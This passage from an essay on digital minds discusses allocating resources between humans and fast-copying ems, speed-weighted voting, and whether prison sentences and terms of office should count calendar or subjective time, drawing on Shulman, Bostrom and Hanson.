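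If cost rises in proportion to speed, running a mind faster creates no more welfare per dollar than copying it, because the same money buys either 1,000 subjective years for one fast mind or one year each for 1,000 slow ones. Low living costs could matter more than speed. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. A government that paid everyone an equal basic income could soon run out of money if digital minds copied themselves freely. If it paid according to who would benefit most, nearly all the money would go to digital minds.

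Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all the world's resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. The third option is almost ideal for someone who wants the greatest total welfare. They suggest that it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could make the world so rich. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's entire economy.

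The compromise works only if extra wealth does less and less for people who are already very rich, and if the economy grows that much. In an economy only ten times the size of today's, a 0.01% share would leave people with a thousandth of what they have now. The compromise also has to last after humans lose the power to enforce it, which brings back the problem of finding guardians who will keep it.

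### Votes, terms and sentences

Political rights are another problem, because one person could become many voters. *Ideas wanted*, a call for suggestions on democracy in an em world, asks how much of "one person, one vote" could be kept. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly but weighting votes by speed could be feasible. One em at 1,000× would then have as many votes as 1,000 copies at human speed, so nobody could gain votes by dividing the same hardware among more minds.

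Speed-weighted voting would be bad for humans, because eight million ems running at 1,000× could match the votes of all eight billion people alive today. Retired ems running at a thousandth of human speed would each have a thousandth of a vote, so the slow lobby that Alexander imagines would need money or allies to make up for this. Wealthy ems could also buy votes by renting more hardware, perhaps just for election day. To prevent this, officials would have to track every em's speed throughout the year, which is presumably why Hanson says the system would need intrusive monitoring.

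Like contracts, laws on prison sentences and terms of office would have to specify whose clock they used. At 1,000×, the difference is enormous:

| | If the law counts calendar time | If the law counts subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year prison sentence | The prisoner experiences 10,000 years | The prisoner is free in 3.7 days |
| Four-year term of office | Fast citizens experience 4,000 years | The next election is in 35 hours |

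If a ten-year sentence is measured by the calendar, a prisoner running 1,000 times faster than a human would experience 10,000 years, which is far harsher than the judge intended. Measuring it by the prisoner's experience instead would end it in less than four days, and a victim living at ordinary speed could meet the offender in the street that week. The prison could avoid both problems by running the offender at human speed, so that offender and victim each experienced ten years. But the other fast minds would have lived through 10,000 years by the time the offender was released. For someone whose friends and family were among them, that might be a worse punishment than prison.

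Slowing down doesn't solve the problem of terms of office, because voters at both speeds share a government. If elections came every 35 hours, people at ordinary speed would face 250 a year and have little time to learn about the candidates. If they came every four calendar years, fast citizens could have to live under a bad government for 4,000 subjective years. A fast city could elect its own council every 35 hours and vote with everyone else every four years on shared matters such as land and electricity. But land and electricity determine how many minds the city can run and how fast, so its residents would have strong reasons not to wait for the next general election.
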